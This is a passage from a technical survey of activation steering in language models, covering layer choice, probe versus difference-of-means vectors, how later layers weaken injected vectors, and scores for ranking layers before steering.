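The good results for Qwen and Phi-4 are weak support for the formula, because two numbers were adjusted for each model to match a single peak. In Qwen, θ is just below the probe's maximum of about 0.56, so the formula predicts no effect until the probe curve has almost levelled off. In Phi-4, τ is 14, so the formula predicts no effect in almost the whole second half of the network. A proper test would set both numbers using some models and predict the peak in others.

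The nine-layer error on MiniCPM follows from the form of the equation. After the layer where the probe is best, the first factor can't exceed its value at that layer and the second can only fall, so the predicted steering peak can't come after the probe's peak, whatever the values of θ and τ. In MiniCPM, the probe was best at layer 10 and steering at layer 19.

Wang and colleagues suggest a third factor, a depth below which steering doesn't work even if the concept is readable. But steering hardly worked on MiniCPM, so the measured peak at layer 19 may be noise. If it is, the MiniCPM result isn't evidence against the formula or a reason to add the third factor.

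The second factor also assumes that more remaining layers mean more useful amplification. Billa measured amplification in Gemma-2-2B by adding a random vector 1% as long as the activation and dividing the change in the output scores by the vector's length. For arithmetic prompts, this ratio, or sensitivity, fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 583 at layer 23, while steering became more effective. Across all 26 layers, the correlation between sensitivity and steering effect ranged from −0.73 to −0.99 for the five types of prompt.

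Sensitivity and steering success both change with depth, so high sensitivity may not be what makes steering fail. Activations also grow with depth, which makes a push of fixed length relatively smaller. Still, the result shows that amplification isn't enough for steering to work. A random push roughly measures the gradient's length, but steering also requires the vector to point along the gradient.

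### A bad layer or a bad vector

In the toy model, the late layer looks worse for steering only because the difference of means is a poor vector there. Other vectors of length 1 at the same layer have quite different effects:

| Direction at the late layer | d′ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 12.6 | 0.16 |
| Difference of means | 12.2 | 0.30 |
| Along o only | 4.0 | 1.00 |

The probe gives r six times as much weight as c or o because r separates the classes most cleanly. This slightly improves d′ but halves the steering effect. Training the vector on the output itself would find o and make the late layer as good as the early one.

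Researchers noticed the difference between probe weights and the difference of means early on. Li and colleagues' truthfulness experiment was one example. Sadeghi and Becker also cite *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), in which Marks and Tegmark studied true and false statements, as evidence that the difference of means can steer better than a trained probe. These comparisons used two fixed directions. The range of directions that Sadeghi and Becker compared comes from one formula:

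w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects for the spread within each class, as a probe does, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. Every direction had the same limit on its side effects.

Probing worked best when λ was about the average variance within a class. At that setting, the truthfulness direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. The main reason is geometric. If only the part of a push that lies along the difference of means changes the output, then

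effect of w / effect of the difference of means ≈ (ratio of the allowed strengths) × cos(w, μ₁ − μ₀)

Near the best probe, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46. The limit on side effects allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which wasn't enough to compensate. Across 14 directions, this estimate had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured effects in the six combinations of model and concept. It predicted the shape of the curve better than the exact values. In LLaMA, for example, the estimate for the best truthfulness probe was 0.38, but the measured value was 0.21.

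The difference of means is not always the best vector. For sentiment, a direction between the two ends steered 27% to 56% better in all three models. When the researchers built the directions from the same texts they steered, this advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For "unknown", the probe direction had 73% to 100% of the effect of the difference of means. Small changes to the vector may make little difference. When Wang and colleagues steered four layers of Qwen toward joy, the plain difference of means had an effect of +0.573, compared with +0.549 after they removed the two main directions of variation.

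Training a separate vector at each layer gives a better indication of what the layer allows. Sinii and colleagues started each vector at zero and adjusted it by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to maths problems and left the model's own weights unchanged. These are the average scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the six benchmarks:

| Steered layer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
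| Any one of layers 0 to 22 | 35.1% to 40.1% |
| 23 | 20.9% |
| 24 | 21.1% |
| 27 (last) | 29.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, no steering | 43.8% |

Once each layer had its own trained vector, the choice among the first 23 layers made little difference. This suggests that some of the sharp peaks in ordinary sweeps come from the quality of the vectors. But Sinii and colleagues didn't test difference-of-means vectors on the same task, and steering for maths reasoning may be less sensitive to the layer than steering for tone. Some of the gain from steering came from making the model's choices less random. The unsteered model scored 24.8% when it always took the most likely token, compared with 14.3% when it sampled.

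Layers 23 and 24 are more likely to be bad layers for steering, since even vectors trained there gave poor results. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the normalization at the input of layer 25. They treat the result at each layer as an upper limit on what adding one fixed vector there can achieve. This is true only if training found the best vector, and a low score could also mean that training got stuck.

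The choice of direction still mattered at layers where training worked well. At both layer 14 and layer 15, a second vector trained with the constraint that it be orthogonal to the original did not match the original's performance.

If steering toward cheerfulness fails at layer 14, the developer can narrow down the cause by computing the gradient g_14, which takes one backward pass per prompt. If the gradient is large but nearly orthogonal to her steering vector, she should try another vector before giving up on the layer. If several vectors, including a trained one, fail at layer 14 but work at other layers at the same relative strength, the problem is more likely to be the layer.

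She shouldn't simply steer along the gradient, though, because it describes only very small changes to the score she chose, and a change that raises the score of "wonderful" may do nothing for the rest of the reply. Azizi and colleagues improved their steering of free text by removing some of the directions the output was most sensitive to. A vector trained on whole replies, at the strength she intends to use, avoids both problems but takes far more work to produce.

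## How later layers undo an early change

A vector added at layer 8 of a 26-layer model passes through 18 more blocks before it reaches the output matrix, and each of them can weaken its effect. Researchers often call any such loss overwriting, but the word covers at least four mechanisms:

- Recomputation: a later block computes the concept again from the unchanged text and writes the original value back.
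- Removal after use: a later block clears the direction once other components have used it.
- Compensation, or self-repair: other components shift their own outputs the opposite way, while the added vector stays in the stream.
- Dilution: nothing removes the vector, but the stream grows, so the vector becomes a smaller share of it.

### Recomputing the concept from the text

Suppose the developer's prompt is a flat complaint about a parking fine, and she adds the cheerfulness vector at layer 8. The words of the complaint haven't changed, so if an attention head at layer 10 computes the tone from them, it gets much the same input as before and writes much the same value for a flat tone.

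The unchanged information can come from two places. If she steers only the last token, later heads still copy from the earlier, unsteered positions. Steering every position removes that source, but each position still holds the features that identify its word, and a later block can compute the tone from those features.

A toy model shows how quickly this can erase a change. Let d be the difference between the steered value of the concept and the value that the text implies, and suppose each block removes 80% of d. A single injection of strength α shrinks to 0.2α after one block and 0.04α after two. The developer can also inject the vector again after every block, and then each new α is added to what is left of the earlier ones:

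| | One injection | An injection after every block |
|---|---|---|
| Steered layer | α | α |
| One block later | 0.2α | 0.2α + α = 1.2α |
| Two blocks later | 0.04α | 0.24α + α = 1.24α |
| Three blocks later | 0.008α | 0.248α + α = 1.248α |

With repeated injection, the change levels off at α / (1 − 0.2), or 1.25α. To have α left two blocks after a single injection, the developer would need to inject 25α, which would probably ruin the text. If she stops after the third injection, the 1.24α falls to about 0.05α within two blocks, so she has to continue until the blocks stop recomputing the concept, or until the change has affected something else that they don't correct.

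How much of an early change survives depends heavily on how much each block removes. If each block removed 10% of the remaining change instead of 80%, a single injection at layer 8 would still have 15% of its strength after 18 blocks. Real blocks won't all correct at the same rate, and some may not correct at all. If only layers 9 to 14 compute tone from the text, no later layer will recompute tone after a change at layer 15.

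Researchers planned for this problem before steering vectors became common. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model to continue games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The model received only lists of moves, but a nonlinear probe could predict the state of each tile from the model's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7% at layer 7. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed the activation at the latest move until the probe classified one tile as flipped, then checked whether the model's predicted moves fitted the new board.

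They thought a change at one layer was unlikely to work because later layers would take in unedited board information from earlier moves. So they edited the activation at a starting layer, let the model compute the next layer, edited that result, and continued this way to the last layer. This reasoning explains their design but doesn't measure how fast a single edit fades. Each edit adjusts the current activation toward the wanted board, so their method is less likely to overshoot than adding a fixed vector repeatedly.

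*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that a linear probe can read the board too, if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Simple vector arithmetic along the probe's directions controlled the model's moves. The paper also reports evidence that the model refines its features from layer to layer, and this processing could correct an early edit.

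### A fading shift in Llama 3.1

An appendix to *Stories in Space* reports a direct observation of fading in a language model. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with its weights compressed to 4 bits, rate short stories on scales such as happiness and sadness after each sentence. They chose layer 9 by probe accuracy, but steering there along the probe's weights did not change the ratings. To find out why, they applied probes to the steered activations at layers throughout the model.

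The happiness reading rose at the steered layer, but the increase disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers steered eight consecutive layers (7 to 14 in the plot, though the main text says seven layers), the shift lasted to the output. They attribute the fading to self-repair. They plot the fading only for happiness, so it is unclear how closely the other concepts follow the same pattern.

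A difference-of-means vector changed the ratings when the researchers added it at a single layer. Later blocks could cause the fading by recomputing happiness from the story, but if they restored the original happiness after any push, that vector should have failed too. The fading is therefore evidence about pushes along probe weights, not evidence that single-layer steering fails in this model.

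The eight-layer steering also stopped at layer 14, with more than half of the model's 32 layers left. In the toy model, blocks that each corrected 80% of the change would have removed almost all of it long before the output. Either the later blocks correct much less than that, or the repeated steering had, by layer 14, changed something that they pass on.

Another possibility is that part of the shift only became invisible to the probes. Each layer has its own probe, with its own weights. If no later block responded to the vector at all, the probe at a later layer k would still register a change of only

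α (w_k · v_l)

where w_k is the probe's weight vector at layer k and v_l is the vector added at layer l. If the two are almost orthogonal, the reading drops to nearly zero although the vector is still there in full. This is a real risk with probe weights, which favour directions with little noise, and those directions can differ between layers. Steering eight layers, each with its own probe's weights, would hide the problem because the last few vectors would suit the probes that come soon after. Computing the overlap takes almost no time and would show how much of the fading needs another explanation.

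### Removal after use and self-repair

Most of the evidence on self-repair comes from ablation experiments, in which researchers replace a component's output, for example with its output on an unrelated text, and measure how much the model's prediction worsens. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They tracked what every other layer contributed directly to the score of the model's top token.

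In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer by replacing its output caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the top token's score. Late MLP layers, which lowered that score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations at the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. On average, the ablations still lowered the score.

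McGrath and colleagues use two simple rules to separate removal from self-repair. An early component contributes x, which normally equals u, and a later component adds f, so the output is y = x + f:

- With erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0.
- With a backup, f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise. If x is deleted, y is still u.

Under both rules, deleting x leaves the output unchanged. The rules differ when steering raises x to u + α. Erasure removes α along with the rest of x, while the backup rule gives y = 2u + α, which keeps all of α. A model's recovery from deletion is therefore weak evidence that it will cancel an added vector. A third rule, f = u − x, would undo both a deletion and an addition. Deletion experiments can't distinguish it from the backup rule, because both give f = u when x is 0.

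The MLP layers in Chinchilla seem to partly erase what earlier layers wrote. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this may free up limited space in the residual stream. A steering vector along a direction the MLPs erase would lose some strength even if no component recomputed the concept.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) compared the score that a single attention head contributes directly to the correct next token, on ordinary text, with the score the model loses when they replace the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 and the loss is only 0.2, other parts of the model have repaired 0.3. They found repair in several model families, but it was noisy, and for the same head it could range from almost none on one token to more than the head's original contribution on another.

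They traced part of it to small sets of neurons that oppose an earlier component. In their example, a component adds x to a token's score and a later one subtracts 0.7x, leaving 0.3x. Deleting the first component also removes most of the second one's output, so the score falls by about 0.3x instead of x. Similarly, if a developer steers by adding α to the first component's contribution and the later one responds in the same proportion, 0.3α remains. This opposition reduces the change by a constant factor, so a larger α can make up for it if the text stays fluent.

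One of Rushing and Nanda's experiments is closer to steering, because it adds a vector instead of deleting one. They multiplied a head's output by three and added it to the stream just before that same head. For one head in GPT2-Medium, this reduced the head's direct contribution in proportion to the amount added. Other heads contributed more, so heads can amplify an added vector as well as counteract it.

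These responses are easier to understand if many layers do overlapping work. Rushing and Nanda discuss a speculative explanation called the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the remaining error in a running guess at the next token. If an earlier head hasn't done a job, a later one with the same ability does it. Under this hypothesis, later layers would also correct a misleading change. But Rushing and Nanda mention evidence against it, including that heads for basic tasks, such as continuing a repeated pattern, don't seem to be repaired.

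### Compensation that is already present

Later layers might start compensating only when a disturbance passes a threshold, or their compensation might grow gradually with the disturbance. The difference matters for steering because, with a threshold, a weak push might pass unopposed and a stronger one might fail. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested which of these happens in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged statements as true or false, and the statements came in pairs that differed only in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict.

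They then varied the core's activation on a scale λ. At λ = 1 it has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between. At each setting, they measured how much each of 81 later directions, such as individual neurons, supported the original verdict. For most of them, a straight line described the result:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

E_r is the support from direction r, own_r is the part of that support that doesn't depend on the core, and γ_r is how the support responds to the core. When γ_r is negative, the direction is a counterweight, which increasingly supports the original verdict as the core moves toward the opposite one. One such neuron, in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, went from opposing the right verdicts by 2.1 to supporting them by 3.9 as the intervention grew. When γ_r is positive, the direction is a relay, which passes the core's change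 on.

Of the 81 directions, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays, and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the values at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. This is evidence against a threshold, at least between the two natural values. The counterweights already oppose the core in the unmodified model, and changing the core only changes how strongly they oppose it.

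The counterweights weakened the intervention but did not undo it. Setting the core to its opposite value still reduced the models' overall preference for the right verdict by 53% to 57%. A developer who pushes a concept that has counterweights can therefore expect a smaller effect, but not necessarily a failure. The size of each response (γ_r) was also partly predictable without running the model, from the match between what the core writes and what the direction reads (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82).

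Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair in general, which goes further than their data. They studied one task and one answer position, and they chose directions whose output favoured or suppressed words related to truth. The ratio of counterweights to relays could be quite different for tone. In GPT-2 Small, on a task about which name completes a sentence, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

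Their scale also shows why one steering strength can act differently on different prompts. If the two statements' core activations differ by Δ, a push of size β toward the opposite value lands at

λ = 1 − 2β/Δ

With β = 2, the core reaches −1 (the natural value for the opposite statement) when Δ = 2, and −7 when Δ = 0.5. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses levelled off beyond −1, so the straight line no longer applies there. A developer who uses one α for all prompts may be making a natural change on some and an extreme one on others.

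### A fixed vector in a growing stream

Dilution weakens an early change even if no later component responds to it. A vector of length 4 has 20% of the length of a stream of length 20. If the stream grows to length 100 by a later layer, the same vector has 4% of its length. Each block normalizes its input, so the later block receives the vector at a fifth of its original relative strength.

Growth of this size is realistic. In GPT-2-XL, the stream's length increases by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. Normalization may be part of the reason. It removes the original length from each block's input, so a block can't easily subtract an old component exactly, but it can write larger new ones. In some models, the length falls over part of the network.

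An early layer can be a good choice despite dilution. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, even though the residual stream grew more than fourfold after that. The vector was still a large share of the input to the blocks just after layer 6, and their response to it could influence the rest of the network.

How the stream's growth affects a vector's direct contribution to the output depends on how the developer sets the vector's strength. At the final normalization, the model divides everything in the stream by the same length, so a vector of length 4 that stays intact makes the same direct contribution whether she added it at layer 5 or layer 25. If she instead scales the vector to 20% of the local activation, it has length 4 where the stream has length 20, and length 20 where the stream has length 100. The early vector then contributes a fifth as much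 directly. Scaling to the local activation, as in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), therefore equalizes the vector's strength relative to the stream only at the layer where she adds it.

The final normalization can also look like self-repair. When Rushing and Nanda deleted a head's output, the stream usually became shorter, so the model divided by a smaller number and all the remaining scores rose. This made up for around 30% of the head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as rough. Ahmad and colleagues could attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalization. The results are compatible because deleting an output tends to shorten the stream, but giving a neuron the opposite value doesn't necessarily do so.

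Adding a vector usually lengthens the stream. A vector 20% as long as the activation and at right angles to it makes the activation about 2% longer, since √(1 + 0.2²) is about 1.02. If the stream is still 2% longer at the output, every original score falls by about 2%, which is too little to explain why a steering vector fails.

### Following the change from layer to layer

The developer can find out what happens to her vector by reading the change again at every layer after the steered one:

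1. Run the model twice over the same finished replies, once with the vector at layer l and once without. With identical text in both runs, any difference comes from the vector and not from different wording.
2. At each later layer k, subtract the unsteered activation from the steered one to get the shift, δ_k.
3. Record the length of δ_k, its share of the activation's length, and the change in the reading of a cheerfulness probe trained at layer k.
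4. Compare that reading with α (w_k · v_l), the change expected if no block responded to the vector.
5. Repeat the runs with several random vectors and with a vector for an unrelated concept, all of the same length.
6. Measure the effect on new replies at the same layer and strength.

The comparison vectors show whether the loss is specific to cheerfulness. If, after four blocks, the component along the original vector is down to 10% for cheerfulness but still at 70% for random vectors and for formality, later blocks are responding to the cheerfulness direction in particular. If it is down to 10% for all of them, the model reduces most changes at that layer, and another vector is unlikely to help.

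The next table gives invented results for a vector added at layer 8. The percentages compare layer 12 with layer 8.

| What happened to the shift | Cheerfulness reading | Length of the whole shift | Change in the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| It died out | 5% | 8% | None |
| It survived unused | 80% | 90% | None |
| It moved to other directions | 5% | 90% | Large |

The reading can also be low while the shift is long and the replies don't change. In that case, the vector has changed the later layers' activations without moving them toward cheerfulness.

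If the shift died out, the unsteered runs help identify the cause. Recomputation keeps the concept in the stream, so a probe at layer 12 should still separate cheerful unsteered replies from flat ones. Removal after use clears the direction in all runs, so the two kinds of reply should become harder to separate along it even without steering. With compensation, the shift along the original vector persists, but the outputs of later components move the scores the opposite way. With pure dilution, δ_k keeps its length while its share of the activation falls.

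A shift can last through the later layers without affecting the output if those layers no longer use the position it is in. *Line of Sight* (2025) steered a model that answers questions about images by adding vectors at the image positions. The effect declined at deeper layers. To find out why, the researchers set all activations at those positions to zero, one layer at a time. Doing this at early layers was catastrophic, but after layer 12 it made almost no difference to the coherence of the replies. The model seems to have moved the information it needed into other positions by then. A vector added to the image positions after layer 12 could therefore persist to the last layer without affecting the answer.

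For text, the developer can run the same check on the positions she steers. If zeroing them from layer 20 onward doesn't affect the reply, changing them at layer 20 is unlikely to affect it either. If zeroing them does affect the reply, the model may still not use the direction for the output she is measuring, as in the speech recognizer whose probe readings changed while its transcription errors hardly did.

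### When fading isn't cancellation

The cheerfulness reading can fall to zero even though the steering works. In the toy model from the previous section, a block copied the coordinate c into o, which determined the output. If a later block then cleared c, an earlier push along c would disappear from c but still change the output through o.

If steering changes the scores, later layers can't have removed the whole shift. If δ_k were zero at every token position after some layer k, all later layers would get the same input in both runs and produce the same scores. Some shift must therefore survive at every layer in between, but its directions and positions still have to be determined.

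Sinii and colleagues measured how later layers change the shift produced by the maths vectors they trained in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At every layer after the injection, they compared the shift at individual tokens with the average shift. In the first of these layers, the cosine similarity was at least 0.8, so the vector had nearly the same effect on every token. The similarity then declined gradually as the shifts drifted apart, before rising again in the later layers. It stayed above 0.3 throughout, so the shifts kept a common direction.

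The shift also became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at those later layers. Someone who measured the shift only along those vectors would have concluded that the model had cancelled it, even though the steering worked. Cosine similarity ignores length, so these measurements don't show whether the shift grew or shrank between layers.

A successful vector may also have little to do with the representation a researcher is watching, even at the layer where it is added. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied a task in which a model must track a changing state. The researchers had already identified a subspace, a small set of directions, that held the state. Editing it directly produced the wanted next state in 80% of cases. A function vector, added without regard to the subspace, did so in 64.3% of held-out cases. It changed the activation by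 2.19 times as much as the matching direct edit, and most of that change lay outside the subspace. The researchers leave open whether later layers convert the vector into the state that the subspace normally holds or the model uses another representation.

The developer can test whether an effect still depends on the direction she is reading. At layer 12 of the steered run, she subtracts only the part of δ_12 that lies along the probe's weights and lets the model continue. If the preference for cheerful words returns to its unsteered level, the effect still depended on that direction. If the preference stays, other directions are enough to produce it. She can also add only that part to an unsteered run at layer 12 to see whether it is enough to produce the effect. The two tests can point to different conclusions because several directions may each carry enough of the change to produce the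 effect.

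## Choosing a layer without steering at all of them

Generating free text with steering at each layer in turn can take most of a day for one concept, so researchers have looked for scores that rank the layers in advance. They compute these scores from the unsteered model's activations, which take one pass over the examples to collect. The developer then steers only at the layers that rank highest.

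A common way to judge such a score is the share of the attainable gain that it recovers:

share = (result at the chosen layer − unsteered result) / (result at the best layer − unsteered result)

If 30% of replies are cheerful without steering, 60% with steering at the chosen layer and 70% at the best layer, the chosen layer achieves 30/40, or 75%, of the best layer's gain. But if steering works about equally well at most layers, a layer picked at random may also reach 75%, in which case the score used to choose the layer didn't help. A useful shortcut has to come close to the best layer and also beat a random layer and a fixed one, such as the middle layer.

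### Logit-lens accuracy

Billa ranks layers by how often the logit lens already gives the right next token:

A_lin(l) = share of prompts for which the correct answer has the highest score in W_U · Norm(h_l)

The developer steers at the layer where A_lin is highest. The method needs prompts with a known one-token answer, but no training. It adds about 10% to the compute needed to run the prompts once, and Billa estimates that it takes about one-thirtieth of the compute of a sweep of a 32-layer model. The idea is that steering should work where the answer is readable through the lens, because a difference-of-means vector acts on the output through the same matrix.

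In Gemma-2-2B, A_lin was zero up to layer 15 for all five types of prompt and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. The table shows the share of the best steering effect that each rule for choosing a layer kept. The second column is the number of prompts used to build the target side of each steering vector.

| Type of prompt | Target prompts | Highest A_lin | Always layer 24 | Highest accuracy of the tuned lens |
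|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 10 | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Word changes | 4 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 88% |
| Analogies | 3 | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 74 | 100% | 92% | −2% |
| Geography | 56 | 0.1% | 79% | 100% |

The rule failed on geography because A_lin peaked at the last layer, at 0.28, where steering had almost no effect. When the last layer was excluded, the rule kept 100% of the best effect for geography too. The exclusion also matters in other models, since A_lin was highest at the last layer for two of the five prompt types in Llama-3.1-8B and for three in Mistral-7B. For those models, Billa reports how closely A_lin and the steering effect agree across layers, but not how much of the best effect the rule would keep.

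Always steering at layer 24, the second to last, kept 79% to 100% of the best effect without using any score. Most of the rule's success in Gemma-2-2B therefore comes from knowing that late layers work for these prompts. The lens improved on the fixed layer only for arithmetic and geography.

A_lin and the steering effect are both close to zero in the early layers and rise late, so anything else that rises late would also correlate with steering. Across all layers and types of prompt, the correlation between A_lin and the steering effect was 0.78, and the partial correlation controlling for layer index was 0.51. This control removes only a linear trend with depth, and both curves look more like a step, so some of the remaining 0.51 may still be due to depth. For geography alone, the partial correlation was 0.37, which could be chance.

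Two of the vectors are also averages over only three and four target prompts, respectively. Billa's guidelines list using fewer than ten prompts as a possible cause of weak steering. An average over three analogies that end in "dark" can easily reflect other features the prompts share.

The tuned lens reads earlier layers more accurately than the cruder lens because it corrects for the different form that information takes there, so it detects the answers two to five layers sooner. Surprisingly, it was a worse guide to steering for four of the five types of prompt. Billa explains that the steering vector gets no such correction on its way to the output, so the cruder lens better matches what steering does.

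A_lin can also help decide whether to steer at all. Across 24 two-way concepts in Gemma-2-2B, such as hot or cold, its peak correlated at 0.86 with the largest steering effect. Much of this correlation comes from concepts for which both the peak and the effect are near zero. Among the 12 concepts with a peak above 0.1, the correlation was 0.52. Billa recommends steering with a difference of means if the peak is above 0.1 and not using that method if it is below 0.05.

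None of this transfers directly to cheerfulness, because a cheerful reply has no single correct first word. Billa suggests using the first token of the answer or the total probability of a set of suitable tokens, but leaves systematic tests to future work. For refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model, he ranked the layers by separability. Across the eight layers where he tested steering, separability had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect. At layers 0 to 2, separability was already 65% to 88%, but steering had no effect or a slightly negative one. From layer 8 onward, separability and the steering effect were both high. This is evidence that separability can guide the choice of layer, at least by ruling out the earliest ones.

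### The discriminability index

Hundia and colleagues rank layers by d′, which they compute from the activations they have already collected for the steering vector. They tested two rules on multiple-choice questions about five behaviours in three models, trying five steering strengths at each layer. The first rule steers at the layer with the highest d′, which takes five runs. The second tries each of the three highest-ranked layers and keeps the one that does best on 50 validation questions, which takes 15 runs. The full sweep of 22 layers takes 110 runs.

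The single layer recovered a median of 83% of the attainable gain, and the best of three recovered 97%. The individual results vary widely. These are the shares of test answers that matched the behaviour:

| Model and behaviour | Unsteered | Highest d′ | Best of top three | Best of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, short-term reward | 24% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, survival instinct | 48% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
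| Gemma-2-9B, hallucination | 32% | 72% | 76% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 36% | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 86% | 82% | 82% | 88% |

Steering at the layer with the highest d′ recovered the whole gain in five of the 15 combinations of model and behaviour. In five others, it recovered less than two thirds, and for sycophancy in Llama it did worse than no steering. The Llama result is weak evidence, because the available gain was only two percentage points, or one question out of 50.

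Hundia and colleagues did not compare d′ with random layers or with a fixed layer, and either might have done well. In Llama and Qwen, the best layers for nearly all behaviours were between 11 and 18, so always steering at layer 14 or 15 could have recovered much of the gain. Testing three layers and keeping the best is also a strong method by itself. If all eight layers from 11 to 18 worked well, three layers drawn at random from the 22 would include at least one of them about 76% of the time.

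The sweep also began at layer 10, so it didn't test whether d′ would rule out the early layers. In Billa's refusal test, separability was already fairly high in those layers, but steering them failed.

In free text, the result depended on which activations the researchers used for the vector and for d′:

| Activations | Highest d′ | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
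| Last token before the reply | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

In Qwen, d′ measured at the last token of the reply was highest at layers 24 to 30 for corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy, but steering worked best at layers 14 to 18. Steering at the best of the three layers with the highest d′ raised sycophancy from 0.39 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best layer in the full sweep raised it to 0.84.

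A larger d′ did not mean a more reliable ranking either. The highest d′ in each model was between 16 and 29 just before the reply, but at most 7 for the average over the reply. Just before the reply, the two sets of prompts differ in a system prompt that tells the model how to behave, and such an instruction is probably easy to detect at many layers. The developer should therefore compare d′ between layers only at the same token position. For cheerful replies, the average over the reply is the best-supported choice.

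### Agreement between examples

An average is a good summary of many differences only if they point in roughly the same direction. Robertson and colleagues measure this with prompt-boundary alignment. They give the model the same question under two instructions, one asking for the concept and one asking for its opposite, and subtract the activations at the last token before the reply. They scale each difference to length 1, which gives vectors u_1 to u_N, and compute

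alignment(l) = average of u_i · u_j over all pairs with i ≠ j

The result is 1 if all the differences point the same way and about 0 if their directions are unrelated. Five pairs of instructions and 100 questions give 500 differences, or 124,750 pairs of differences. A shorter route gives the same number. If ū is the mean of the N vectors, then

alignment(l) = (N‖ū‖² − 1) / (N − 1)

Computing the score requires only the prompts, so the model doesn't have to write any replies. Computing the steering vector still requires replies, because Robertson and colleagues found that vectors averaged over the replies steer better.

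When an automated search over layers and strengths was limited to the 15 layers with the highest alignment, it needed an average of 8.2 trials to reach 95% of the best utility found, down from 13.7 with all layers (a 39.8% reduction). These averages cover 20 concepts and three models. The best utility changed by only 0.16 points on average. In Gemma-2-2B, where a trial takes about four and a half minutes, 5.5 fewer trials would save about 25 minutes per concept.

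Some of this saving would come from any restriction, because a smaller space is quicker to search. Fifteen layers are 19% of Llama 3.3 70B's layers and 58% of Gemma-2-2B's. Comparing these results with a search of 15 random layers, or the middle 15, would show how much alignment adds. The measure also slightly favours a restricted search, because each run has to reach 95% of the best utility found in that run. A search that misses the best setting has a lower target and can reach it sooner.

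The restriction made the final result noticeably worse for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. For references to the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma-2-2B, for example, the restricted search missed the late layers that worked best.

Robertson and colleagues found that these failures occurred mainly where the alignment curve at the last prompt token was largely uncorrelated with the curve computed from averages over the replies. The developer can compute both curves before steering and search more layers if the correlation is low.

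### LayerNavigator and TopoSteer

LayerNavigator, which Sun, Peng and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines separability with agreement. It gives each layer the sum of two scores, D + C. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, describe the discriminability score as

D = B / (B + W)

where B is the variation between the two classes along the steering vector and W is the variation within them. The consistency score C is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference for each individual pair of examples.

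These scores are closely related to the previous ones. With equally large classes, and B and W both measured as variances,

D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

so a d′ of 3.1 corresponds to a D of 0.71. If a researcher computes both from the same activations, D and d′ rank the layers in the same order. Likewise, if the steering vector is the mean of the unit-length differences, C equals ‖ū‖, which fixes the alignment score as well. In practice, the rankings can differ because researchers read different token positions and scale the activations differently.

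Nguyen and colleagues' method, TopoSteer, favours nearly the opposite property. They first standardize each coordinate of a layer's activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over all examples. They then subtract one activation in each pair from the other and treat the differences as points in space. A minimum spanning tree connects all the points by straight lines with the smallest possible total length, which takes 699 lines for 700 pairs. They score each layer by the length of its tree and steer at the layer where the tree is longest.

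Moving all the points by the same amount doesn't change the tree, so the score doesn't depend on the average difference, which is the steering vector. It depends on how much the pairs' differences vary around that average. Separation between the classes affects the score only through the standardization, which makes the tree shorter when the classes are further apart.

An invented example shows the conflict. It has four pairs of activations with two coordinates each, and it omits the standardization. The two activations in each pair are on opposite sides of the origin, at the same distance from it.

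| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (5, 0), (3, 0), (4, 1), (4, −1) | (7, 0), (1, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3) |
| Steering vector | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Discriminability D | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Consistency C | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Alignment | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Tree length | 4.2 | 12.7 |

The steering vector is the same at both layers. Discriminability, consistency and alignment all favour layer A, where the pairs agree more closely, but TopoSteer chooses layer B.

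Nguyen and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the variation around fixed class means grows, the tree gets longer and D gets smaller. The two scores can therefore rank layers in opposite orders, but the proof gives no reason to expect better steering where the pairs vary more. Steering might even be worse there, because a single vector represents scattered differences poorly. The case for TopoSteer therefore depends on the experiments.

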